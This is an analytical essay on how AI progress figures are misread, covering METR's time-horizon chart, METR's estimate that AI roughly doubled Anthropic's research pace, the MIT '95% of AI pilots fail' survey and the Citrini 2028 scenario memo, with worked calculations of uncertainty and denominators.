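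Nine months after the paper appeared, one of its main authors wrote a note for METR about how people misread it. The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, but the note says some people read it as how long an AI can work by itself. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* defines task length correctly but then says that METR asks, "How long can the model keep working on its own?" An AI is usually several times faster than a human on the tasks it can do, so it may finish a "four-hour" task in well under an hour.

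Another misreading is that people can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon. METR's author points out that some work is not worth automating until AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even where failures do little harm, someone has to find them. Suppose a programmer gives an AI a four-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the work by hand in the half of cases where the AI fails. This takes an average of 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 hours, which saves a quarter of the time. If checking takes two hours, the programmer saves nothing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as the longest task a model can complete, which leaves out the failures.

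The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate those with some confidence, but the chart doesn't identify them.

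The figure also applies to particular kinds of work. METR's author reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon becomes two to six minutes. The author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

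Readers can also take the estimates to be more precise than they are. The author admitted not knowing whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last one. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. METR addresses most of these misreadings in a list of questions below the chart, but people who see only a screenshot will miss it.

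### Why the trend is sturdier than the points

If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon on the chart would be too. Correcting the error would lower the whole line on a logarithmic scale but leave its slope, and so the doubling time, unchanged. Even a tenfold error would amount to only 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the original rate. METR's author therefore considers the slope more important than any model's exact horizon.

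*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were much less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

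ErnestScribbler also counted the people who tried a task and failed. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR averages only the successful times. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own alternatives lowered them. Cutting METR's estimate by a third therefore wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

The trend is more sensitive to errors that grow with task length. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the one-hour tasks are labeled correctly but the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, there were only three doublings, at more than five months each. METR's economist Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. ErnestScribbler raised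 a related concern, that stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, but could not test it and asked METR for the data.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that AI improves in equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, while elsewhere METR's assumption is close to right. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a constant pace would appear to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down. The chart therefore doesn't support Coast FM's statement that AI is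 getting "twice as good" every seven months. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can see where the scale is uneven.

The doubling time also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human professionals, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts, so even a perfectly measured trend wouldn't settle how to extend it.

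METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for support outside software and found similar trends on other benchmarks, though from noisier data. The critic in Transformer replied that many of those benchmarks share the flaws of METR's own, since they rely on guesses of how long the tasks take people, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. The guesses mainly make the individual horizons less reliable. Training for the tests is a more serious worry because, if it intensifies over time, it can make the trend steeper than progress on ordinary work.

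### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives Naam's company figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which would make the extrapolations roughly nine and six hours.

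Naam compared the companies' data with estimated horizons, not ones that METR had measured. These larger numbers come from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to METR's scale. Naam acknowledges that the index may not be ideal for this, and also considers the replies that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies and that some tasks in the company data may be impossible.

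Tasks that nobody could complete can greatly shorten an AI's 80% horizon. The AI in the worked example has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to seven minutes. If 19% are impossible, it drops below one minute. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling only to about two and a half hours when 15% of requests are impossible. So a small difference in how two organisations choose tasks could produce much of the ratio that Naam found. A manager still has to deal with failed requests, whatever the reason, so the shorter horizon may be more useful for planning.

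Other evidence points to a real gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. But METR's author had already written that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The chart's points can be roughly right for self-contained software tasks while the company data are right for messier ones. The data do count against treating an extrapolation of the chart as a description of everyday work, as many of the chart's admirers have done.

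Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026, which is harder to answer. A constant gap between the two would leave the trend intact, but a widening gap suggests that progress on METR's kind of task is carrying over less and less to work at OpenAI. Four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder work as they learn to trust it, which would hold the measured horizon down. But if the gap keeps widening with the mix of tasks held fixed, the chart's doubling time will be a poor guide to AI progress on ordinary research work.

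### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, the day before Naam's post. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

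Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth per year, the same rate that the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found after METR enlarged its task suite in January. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and the new figure shows no slowdown yet. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and errors in the lengths of long tasks can distort the trend. The 3.6-month figure therefore deserves less confidence than the original paper's seven months, which covered a far wider range of task lengths for the amount of guesswork involved.

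It is also unclear what counts as a week-long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could solve them separately. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are similar, since a team can split them into pieces that take days or weeks. An AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might then make progress on projects of almost any size, and a six-month horizon would mean little more than a two-week one. Cunningham has suggested measuring how long a *team* of people would need instead.

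The update responds to earlier misreadings mainly with a set of tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR has only a few such tasks and gives no doubling time for them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

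Both Newsroom America and Faisal mention the weakness on judgment in their headlines, so even a hurried reader learns that the chart doesn't cover all work. But both articles give the original doubling time as four months, when the 2025 paper's main figure was seven, so the change to the new rate looks smaller than it is. Faisal also writes that AI "can now finish" a week of human work, and neither article mentions that the horizon stands for success only half of the time, or gives an interval. METR could make reporters less likely to omit the success rate by including it in the sentence it expects people to copy, for example "AI now has even odds of completing software tasks that take people a week".

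## METR's estimate of how far AI speeds up progress at Anthropic

Two weeks before METR updated the chart, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Researchers care about this because if AI helps to build better AI, each improvement could speed up the next, which they call recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project moved its arrival dates largely because of this estimate. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for it, and it falls almost exactly on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

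### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information.

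The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though METR neither asked for nor received access to them. METR could date an unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got to use it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With public models alone, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the internal models made that argument hard to defend and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

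METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

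### From a benchmark index to "about twice"

The number outsiders can examine most easily comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used. METR compared how fast the index grew from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it grew afterward. If the score had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9, and one year at the new pace would bring nearly as much progress as two years at the old pace.

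EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported most of the main figures, and Bot Mutiny added the figure for all developers.

| What METR estimated | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
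| Overall judgment on well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 1.4 in the third row lies outside the 95% interval in the first, which is possible because the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would think the estimate much more certain than it is.

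METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is only catching up. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight.

The last row is the judgment of most of the team, and it also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. METR attached no probability to the range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz repeated the range but labelled it "CI", short for confidence interval. Readers who take it as a 95% range will think the true figure has about a one in 40 chance of being above 3, but if METR meant something like an 80% range, the chance is about one in ten. METR could have written "we put 80% on 1.3 to 3", or whatever probability the team believed, in no more space than it took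 to say that these values would not be surprising.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

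The 80% applies to the increase, so it doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the work. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 2, the increase is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. By this simple arithmetic, AI raised the rate to 1.8 times its old value. A new rate of 1.9 would give 1.72, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project compared with its model.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the answers, which people gave by emoji, as very loose evidence. Such estimates can be wrong, as they were in METR's 2025 trial, where programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Even if the employees' estimate were accurate, it would not measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's overall progress, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training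 run.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded on X that outsiders could check less of METR's work because of the redactions, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

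The redactions affected some conclusions much more than others. Readers can see the benchmark estimate and argue about how METR fitted it. They can see much less of METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, and they can't see the analysis behind its finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. These two judgments matter most to anyone worried about self-improving AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team with the same files could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

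METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended significantly on it. It did so at the top of the assessment and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

This practice is useful partly because METR's statements differ from one review to the next, and readers would soon learn to skip a warning that appeared on every publication. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) stated that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but had made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, said that, except where noted, nothing else METR had been asked to leave out was important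 to its conclusions. Readers who know these statements can tell that they have to take considerably more on trust in the November assessment.

But readers can't tell from such a statement how much the hidden evidence changed the answer. Suppose the public evidence alone pointed to a speedup of 1.4, and the private evidence raised it to 2. Or suppose the public evidence already pointed to 2, and the private evidence only made METR more confident. METR could truthfully attach the same warning in both cases, though a sceptical reader should respond very differently. If METR gave one estimate from the public evidence and another from all of it, readers could distinguish the cases without METR revealing any secrets.

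In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its February models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the published evidence didn't establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey. By the same standard, the published part of the November assessment doesn't establish its conclusion either, and METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

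An independent evaluator's judgment is still stronger evidence than a company's unsupported word, and it would be stronger if a second group could review the same material. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could allow such a review without revealing the details to competitors.

### A speedup of about two and a threshold of exactly two

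Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company did so with less conviction than before, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure further improvement.

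METR had access to a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

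METR was right about the wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of a central estimate of 1.97, but it is equally true of 1.2, and most readers would assume a figure well below 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

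METR's own benchmark estimate shows how little the two sides of such a line differ. Assume that the possible true values follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a natural choice for ratios, since it treats half and double as equally far from one. To match the width of the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the bell curve needs a standard deviation of

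σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159.

The chance that the true value exceeds 2 is then 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln m)/σ), where m is the centre of the distribution and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If m is METR's estimate of 1.9, the chance is about 37%. But 1.9 is slightly below the middle of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8) ≈ 2.05. If m is 2.05, the chance is about 56%.

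Describing the estimate as either "below two" or "above two" is misleading, because each description would be wrong roughly half the time. Including the uncertainty that the interval leaves out would widen the spread and, if the centre stayed the same, move the probabilities of being above and below two closer to 50%. "About two, with roughly even odds of being above it" is accurate and just as easy to understand.

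A threshold is meant to trigger a decision, and that decision need not wait until the chance of a crossing passes 50%. Suppose that missing a real crossing would be four times as bad as a false alarm. At a 20% chance of a crossing, the expected harm from waiting (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) equals the expected harm from acting (0.8 × 1 = 0.8), so acting is better whenever the chance is higher than 20%. Both 37% and 56% are well above that. A company that published its chance of having crossed the threshold, and the chance at which it would act, would have much less reason to argue about whether 1.97 counts as two.

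METR's baseline may also differ from the one that defines the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Progress must be twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must plausibly be the reason. METR's baseline is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 10% higher than this baseline, progress would have to reach 2.2 times the baseline. With the distribution centred on 1.9, the chance of that is about 18%, just under the 20% in the example above, so a small change of baseline could reverse the decision.

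Within three months, readers could find several verdicts on the same threshold. Anthropic wrote in August that AI's effect had not reached a factor of two, and later, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The verdicts concern different dates and slightly different quantities, but much of the disagreement comes from giving a yes-or-no answer about a number close to two.

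### How the number became a forecast of superintelligence

News reports varied in how much of the uncertainty they included. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, carried a summary line that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The line gives no range and doesn't mention well-specified tasks, and readers could easily take it to mean that new models will come out twice as often. EconoTimes gave the interval, the spread across analyses and the range of 1.3 to 3 in a short article, and said in its subheading that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, covered the 1.1 to 2.9 range, the 1.4 figure and the redactions in three paragraphs. Both accounts are brief, so lack of space is a poor reason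 to leave the uncertainty out.

Cotra argued that if AI had doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Suppose progress used to come two-thirds from better algorithms and one-third from more training compute, or two units and one unit a year. If compute still supplies one unit, doubling the total to six requires five from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so 2.5 times the algorithmic progress takes 2.5² ≈ 6 times the labour. Cotra raised this guess to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

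Cotra called this very uncertain. But the calculation starts from about two, and the squaring magnifies any error in that number. Here is the same arithmetic for the range that METR would not have found surprising, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Overall speedup | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

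The highest figure for overall speedup is 2.3 times the lowest, while the highest for labour is nearly eight times the lowest. Cotra found it striking that the guess of 10 was close to the employees' 12, but emoji votes can't add much support to the guess. Earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speedup of labour very unlikely for the models of that time.

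Cotra's subtitle goes further and says that, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". METR had measured a faster pace, but it also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Whether the pace will keep rising is a separate question. Cotra's "if" and "naive" make that clear, but someone repeating the claim could easily drop those words.

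How much people changed their minds also depended on what they had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz, who already believed that progress was accelerating, changed his views only slightly and was surprised that others were surprised.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) handles the inference most carefully, although it omits METR's range. Davidson moved strongly towards believing that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards believing that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second belief needs more evidence, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research down later. Davidson argued that a doubling of the pace from extra labour already rules out the strongest versions of the compute objection. A doubling would rule them out, but METR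 would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times, which would be much weaker evidence against them.

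## Two AI reports that were followed by falls in share prices

In August 2025, shares in Nvidia and other AI companies fell after Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from a survey that people misdescribed. In February 2026, the US market fell on the first trading day after a small research firm published a memo set in an imagined 2028, with numbers that were openly invented. Journalists partly blamed each report for the fall that followed.

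### Where the 95% came from

In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) studied what companies were getting out of generative AI, which produces text, code or images. They wrote the report with Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops ways for AI agents to find and deal with one another online. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The page after the cover labels the results "Preliminary Findings".

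The 95% comes from a chart about task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for one kind of work, such as reviewing contracts. Sixty percent of the organizations had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Success meant that users or executives had remarked on "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". The appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results. The authors measured returns six months after the pilot, a period they concede may be too short. They also call the chart only "directionally accurate", because it relies on what individuals told them and not on company accounts.

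So out of every 100 organizations, 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded:

5 / 100 = 5% of all organizations

5 / 20 = 25% of the organizations that ran a pilot

Of the 95 without a success, 80 had never run a pilot, so they should not be counted as having failed.

For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50% of organizations had piloted and 40% had implemented, Challapally and colleagues used the right denominator: organizations that had run a pilot. They put the success rate at about 83%, although 40 out of 50 is 80%. A reader who compares that 83% with the 5% for task-specific tools will conclude that chatbots succeed about 17 times as often. With the same denominator for both, the rates are 80% and 25%, so chatbots succeed about three times as often.

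Even the 25% is a share of organizations, and the chart doesn't show what share of *pilots* succeeded. If the 20 organizations ran five pilots each, and five organizations had one success each, then only 5 of 100 pilots succeeded. The interviewers asked how many pilots each company had launched and how many it now used at scale, but the report doesn't give the totals, so "95% of pilots fail" could be true by coincidence.

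The samples are also very small. If the chart describes the 52 organizations in the interviews, 5% is two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%. The corrected figure is even less certain because it rests on about ten organizations that ran a pilot. Three successes out of ten give an interval of about 7% to 65%.

### How the denominator changed

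The confusion began in the report itself, which uses 5% and 95% to describe different things. Its summary says that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" and, two sentences later, that just 5% of AI pilots are making millions. Further on, the report gives 5% as the share of custom tools that reach production and refers to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

Journalists therefore had several versions of the finding to choose from. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) first described it in terms of organizations, then quoted the sentence about pilots. In Fortune, the headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) referred to pilots, and two days later Nolan's *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (2025) referred to companies that invest in generative AI. The headline of Redmond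 Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) gave the figure as a share of investments.

These shares can differ widely. If ten companies each make ten AI investments, and one investment at each company pays off, only 10% of the investments succeed but every company gets a return.

The definition of success also changed. The chart counts gains in productivity *or* profit, so a tool that saved employees a lot of time could qualify. The report's summary describes success as "extracting millions in value", and Estrada described it as "rapid revenue acceleration", a standard the same tool would probably fail. Estrada also cited 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, while the report gives 52 and 153.

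Challapally and colleagues also write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. The overall rate would have to fall between those two figures, so they fit neither 5% nor 25%. A table on the same page labels nearly the same numbers "% of Deployments", which would make them shares of the successful projects and would explain why they add up to about 100. If so, buying must have worked more than twice as often as building, because the authors saw far more attempts to build. Estrada wrote that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often", which would put their success rate at about 22% instead of 33%.

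### Critics and defenders of the survey

The podcast host Wiblin attacked both the headline and the report in February 2026. He pointed out the error in the denominator and argued that the standard for success was very high, because a project that broke even, or was on course to make a profit the following year, would count as a failure. Staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI for their work, often through personal accounts, but the report treated this as less important because it had little effect on profits.

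Wiblin also objected to how the authors released the report. When Fortune's story spread, the link to the report led to a form that asked for readers' personal details and why they were interested, so most people who repeated the number couldn't easily check it or see the word "preliminary". According to Wiblin, the authors all worked on the kind of AI agents that the report recommended as the solution, and the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

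Most of this is right, but Wiblin's own summary, that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", overstates the result. It confuses organizations with applications, and a satisfied user's remark about productivity is not evidence of profit. The standard for success required a large effect but little proof of it.

Fortune's AI editor partly defended the finding in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025). He thought it resembled earlier findings, such as a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Kahn mentioned NANDA's possible incentive but saw no sign that it had skewed the results. The comparison makes it plausible that many pilots fail, but it doesn't support the 95% figure in particular, since Kahn also cites an S&P Global survey in which companies had abandoned 42% of their generative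 AI pilots.

Kahn's better point is that investors missed the report's explanation of the failures. Challapally and colleagues blamed them mainly on tools that don't learn from feedback or fit into existing work, and recommended buying better ones. An investor who sold Nvidia shares because AI models didn't work was reacting to a claim the report didn't make.

### A memo dated June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm in New York, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a memo written as if on 30 June 2028. In its scenario, which starts from an idea by the investor Alap Shah, AI becomes so capable that companies replace office workers with it and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Those workers had been the country's biggest spenders. As they cut back, other companies lose sales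 and turn to AI to protect their profits.

In the memo's imagined crisis, unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits hit 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Workers' share of national income has fallen to 46%, from 56% in 2024, and house prices in San Francisco are down 11% in a year. If mortgages fail next, the imagined authors expect the S&P 500 to fall to about 3,500, 57% below its peak.

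The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and describes its subject as "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. The last lines remind readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of the events won't happen. The thousands of words in between are written as if in 2028, with invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. Like the scenario *AI 2027*, the memo is full of exact dates. It also names real companies, but it never says how likely the crisis is.

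Citrini's AI report had over 22 million views on X by Monday, according to FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026). *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the newsletter writer Linas, gives 16 million. Linas adds that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, shared the report with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

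OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduced the label in full, and City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* quoted it. However, Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) made a forecast in its headline: "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) said that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment, without mentioning that the number came from a story.

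Traders also began betting on the scenario. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains that prediction markets count it as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The odds reflect traders' beliefs, rather than Citrini's, about those conditions.

In June, Citrini (2026) wrote in *Macro Memo* that it remained "medium-term bullish" on US shares. This fits the statement that the story was not a prediction, but it would also fit a belief in the story, because share prices in it rise until October 2026.

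### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). The reply noted that unemployment was 4.28%, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that daily use of AI at work had been steady. Flight expects companies to adopt AI slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as they have adopted other technologies. If companies tried to automate office work all at once, demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

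The reply also raises an accounting objection. Everything an economy produces is counted as spending by consumers, businesses, governments or foreign buyers, so output can't rise while total spending collapses. This is a fair criticism of what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers. Suppose consumers account for $70 of every $100 of output, as in the memo, and cut their spending by 5%. Other spending then has to rise by $3.50 to keep output level. If AI investment alone filled the gap, it would have to grow from the $2 that Flight estimates for 2026 to $5.50. But in the memo the biggest technology companies spend $600–800 billion a year on data centers, not much more than the $650 billion Flight gives for AI investment now. The objection doesn't apply to the later part of the memo's story, in which output falls.

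The current data are weaker evidence against the memo, because Citrini agreed that the feedback loops "have not begun". Flight mocked the idea of inferring the future of work "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though Citrini had claimed no such certainty. So Flight argued against the memo as a forecast, even while using the word "hypothetical". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the memo "financial fiction" and presented Flight's reply as having defeated it.

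### What else was in the news

Fortune published Estrada's story at 6:54 a.m. on Monday 18 August 2025, before the US market opened. The sharp fall came on Tuesday, when Nvidia lost 3.5% and Palantir, which sells data and AI software, lost nearly 10%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.6% and the Nasdaq, an index with more technology companies, 1.5%. According to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 8/19/2025* (2025), this was the S&P 500's third straight loss since a record the week before. The slide had begun on Friday, before the story was published, and a whole trading day passed between the story and the sharp fall. The timing does not prove that the story caused the fall, though traders may have needed a day to notice it.

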